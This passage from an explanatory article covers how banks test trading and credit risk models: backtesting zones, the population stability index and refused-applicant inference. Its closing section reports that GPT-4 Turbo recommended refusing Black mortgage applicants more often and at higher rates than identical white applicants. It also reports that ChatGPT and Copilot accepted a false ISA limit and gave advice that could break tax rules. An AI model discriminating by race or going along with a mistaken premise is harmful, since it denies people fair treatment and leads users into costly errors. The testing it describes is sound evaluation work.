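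Pr(k) = (250 choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding these up for each zone shows how often the test misjudges a model:

| True chance of a breach each day | Average breaches a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

Among 20 banks with correct models, about two would land in the yellow zone each year by chance. A model with twice the intended breach rate would be rated green 44% of the time. Four years of data would distinguish the correct model from the faulty one much better, with averages of 10 and 20 breaches, but the bank may have changed its model by then.

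The count also does not reflect the size or timing of losses. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $200 million on each of four days in one week, the model is still classified as green. A bank can also avoid breaches by exaggerating its risk, but this requires it to hold more capital and makes the estimate less informative.

*Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found signs of overstatement in data extracted from Canadian banks' annual reports. Over 7,354 trading days, there were two breaches where about 74 were expected. These banks would have easily passed the supervisors' test, even though their estimates were plainly too high. The researchers needed only the published estimates and results, without access to the models.

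### Loans that nobody made

Results for a trading model arrive every day, but results for a credit model may take a year or more. If a bank starts using a model in January 2026 to predict defaults within 12 months, the bank won't have complete results for that year's loans until the end of 2027. By then, interest rates and applicants may have changed.

Banks look for earlier warnings, such as missed first payments. They also compare the scores of new applicants with those of earlier ones, often using the population stability index:

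PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share), summed over the score bands.

Suppose the share of applicants with low scores rises from 30% to 45%, while the share with medium scores falls from 40% to 35% and the share with high scores falls from 30% to 20%. The index is then 0.061 + 0.007 + 0.041 = 0.11, just above the 0.1 at which banks commonly start to investigate. The index needs no repayment data, so it does not change when a recession makes the same kinds of applicant default more often.

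Waiting doesn't show a bank whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 24 of those borrowers default. The default rate among borrowers is 4%. If the bank had lent to everyone, the total could have been anywhere from 24 defaults (2.4%) to 424 (42.4%), depending on how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. A model that wrongly refuses hundreds of reliable people can therefore have an excellent record on the loans it approves.

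Lenders cannot see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they often assume that these applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same score. This assumption fails if a loan officer refused them because of something the data do not record. A lender can also check whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but those another bank accepted were probably better risks than those every bank refused.

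The most reliable way to estimate how many refused applicants would have defaulted is to lend to a few of them, chosen at random. If a bank refuses 40,000 people a year, lends to 400 of them anyway and sees 40 default, it can estimate the default rate of the whole group at between about 7% and 13%. Defaults cost the bank money and can harm the borrowers too. Banks therefore have good reason to keep these loans small and leave out the riskiest applicants, but they then learn nothing about the applicants they leave out.

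Outsiders have even less data. US lenders have to report their mortgage applications and decisions, and the government publishes much of this data, including applicants' race and income. Researchers can use it to compare approval rates between groups. But the public files do not include credit scores or repayment records, so researchers cannot use them to tell which refusals were mistakes.

### Language models as lenders and advisers

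Some tests need no repayment data. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the US data and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Their main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

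The model recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher for the same interest rate. At a credit score of 640, the model approved 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

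The experiment shows that race changed the recommendation. It cannot show whether 95% or 80% was closer to the right approval rate, because nobody knows which of these invented applicants would have repaid. The researchers stated each applicant's race, which a bank would not normally do, although a name or neighbourhood can reveal it. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the figures do not describe the models banks can buy today.

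A bank or supervisor can repeat the experiment on a current product without seeing its code. Suppose it sends 1,000 matched pairs of applications and the product treats both applicants alike in 960. In the other 40, it approves only the white applicant 30 times and only the Black applicant 10 times. If race made no difference, those 40 would tend to split evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 such tests.

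Advice is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer, but a tester can plant a mistake in the question and see whether the tool notices it. In 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law and other consumer subjects. Expert reviewers gave the tools overall scores from 55% to 71%. One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, although the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.
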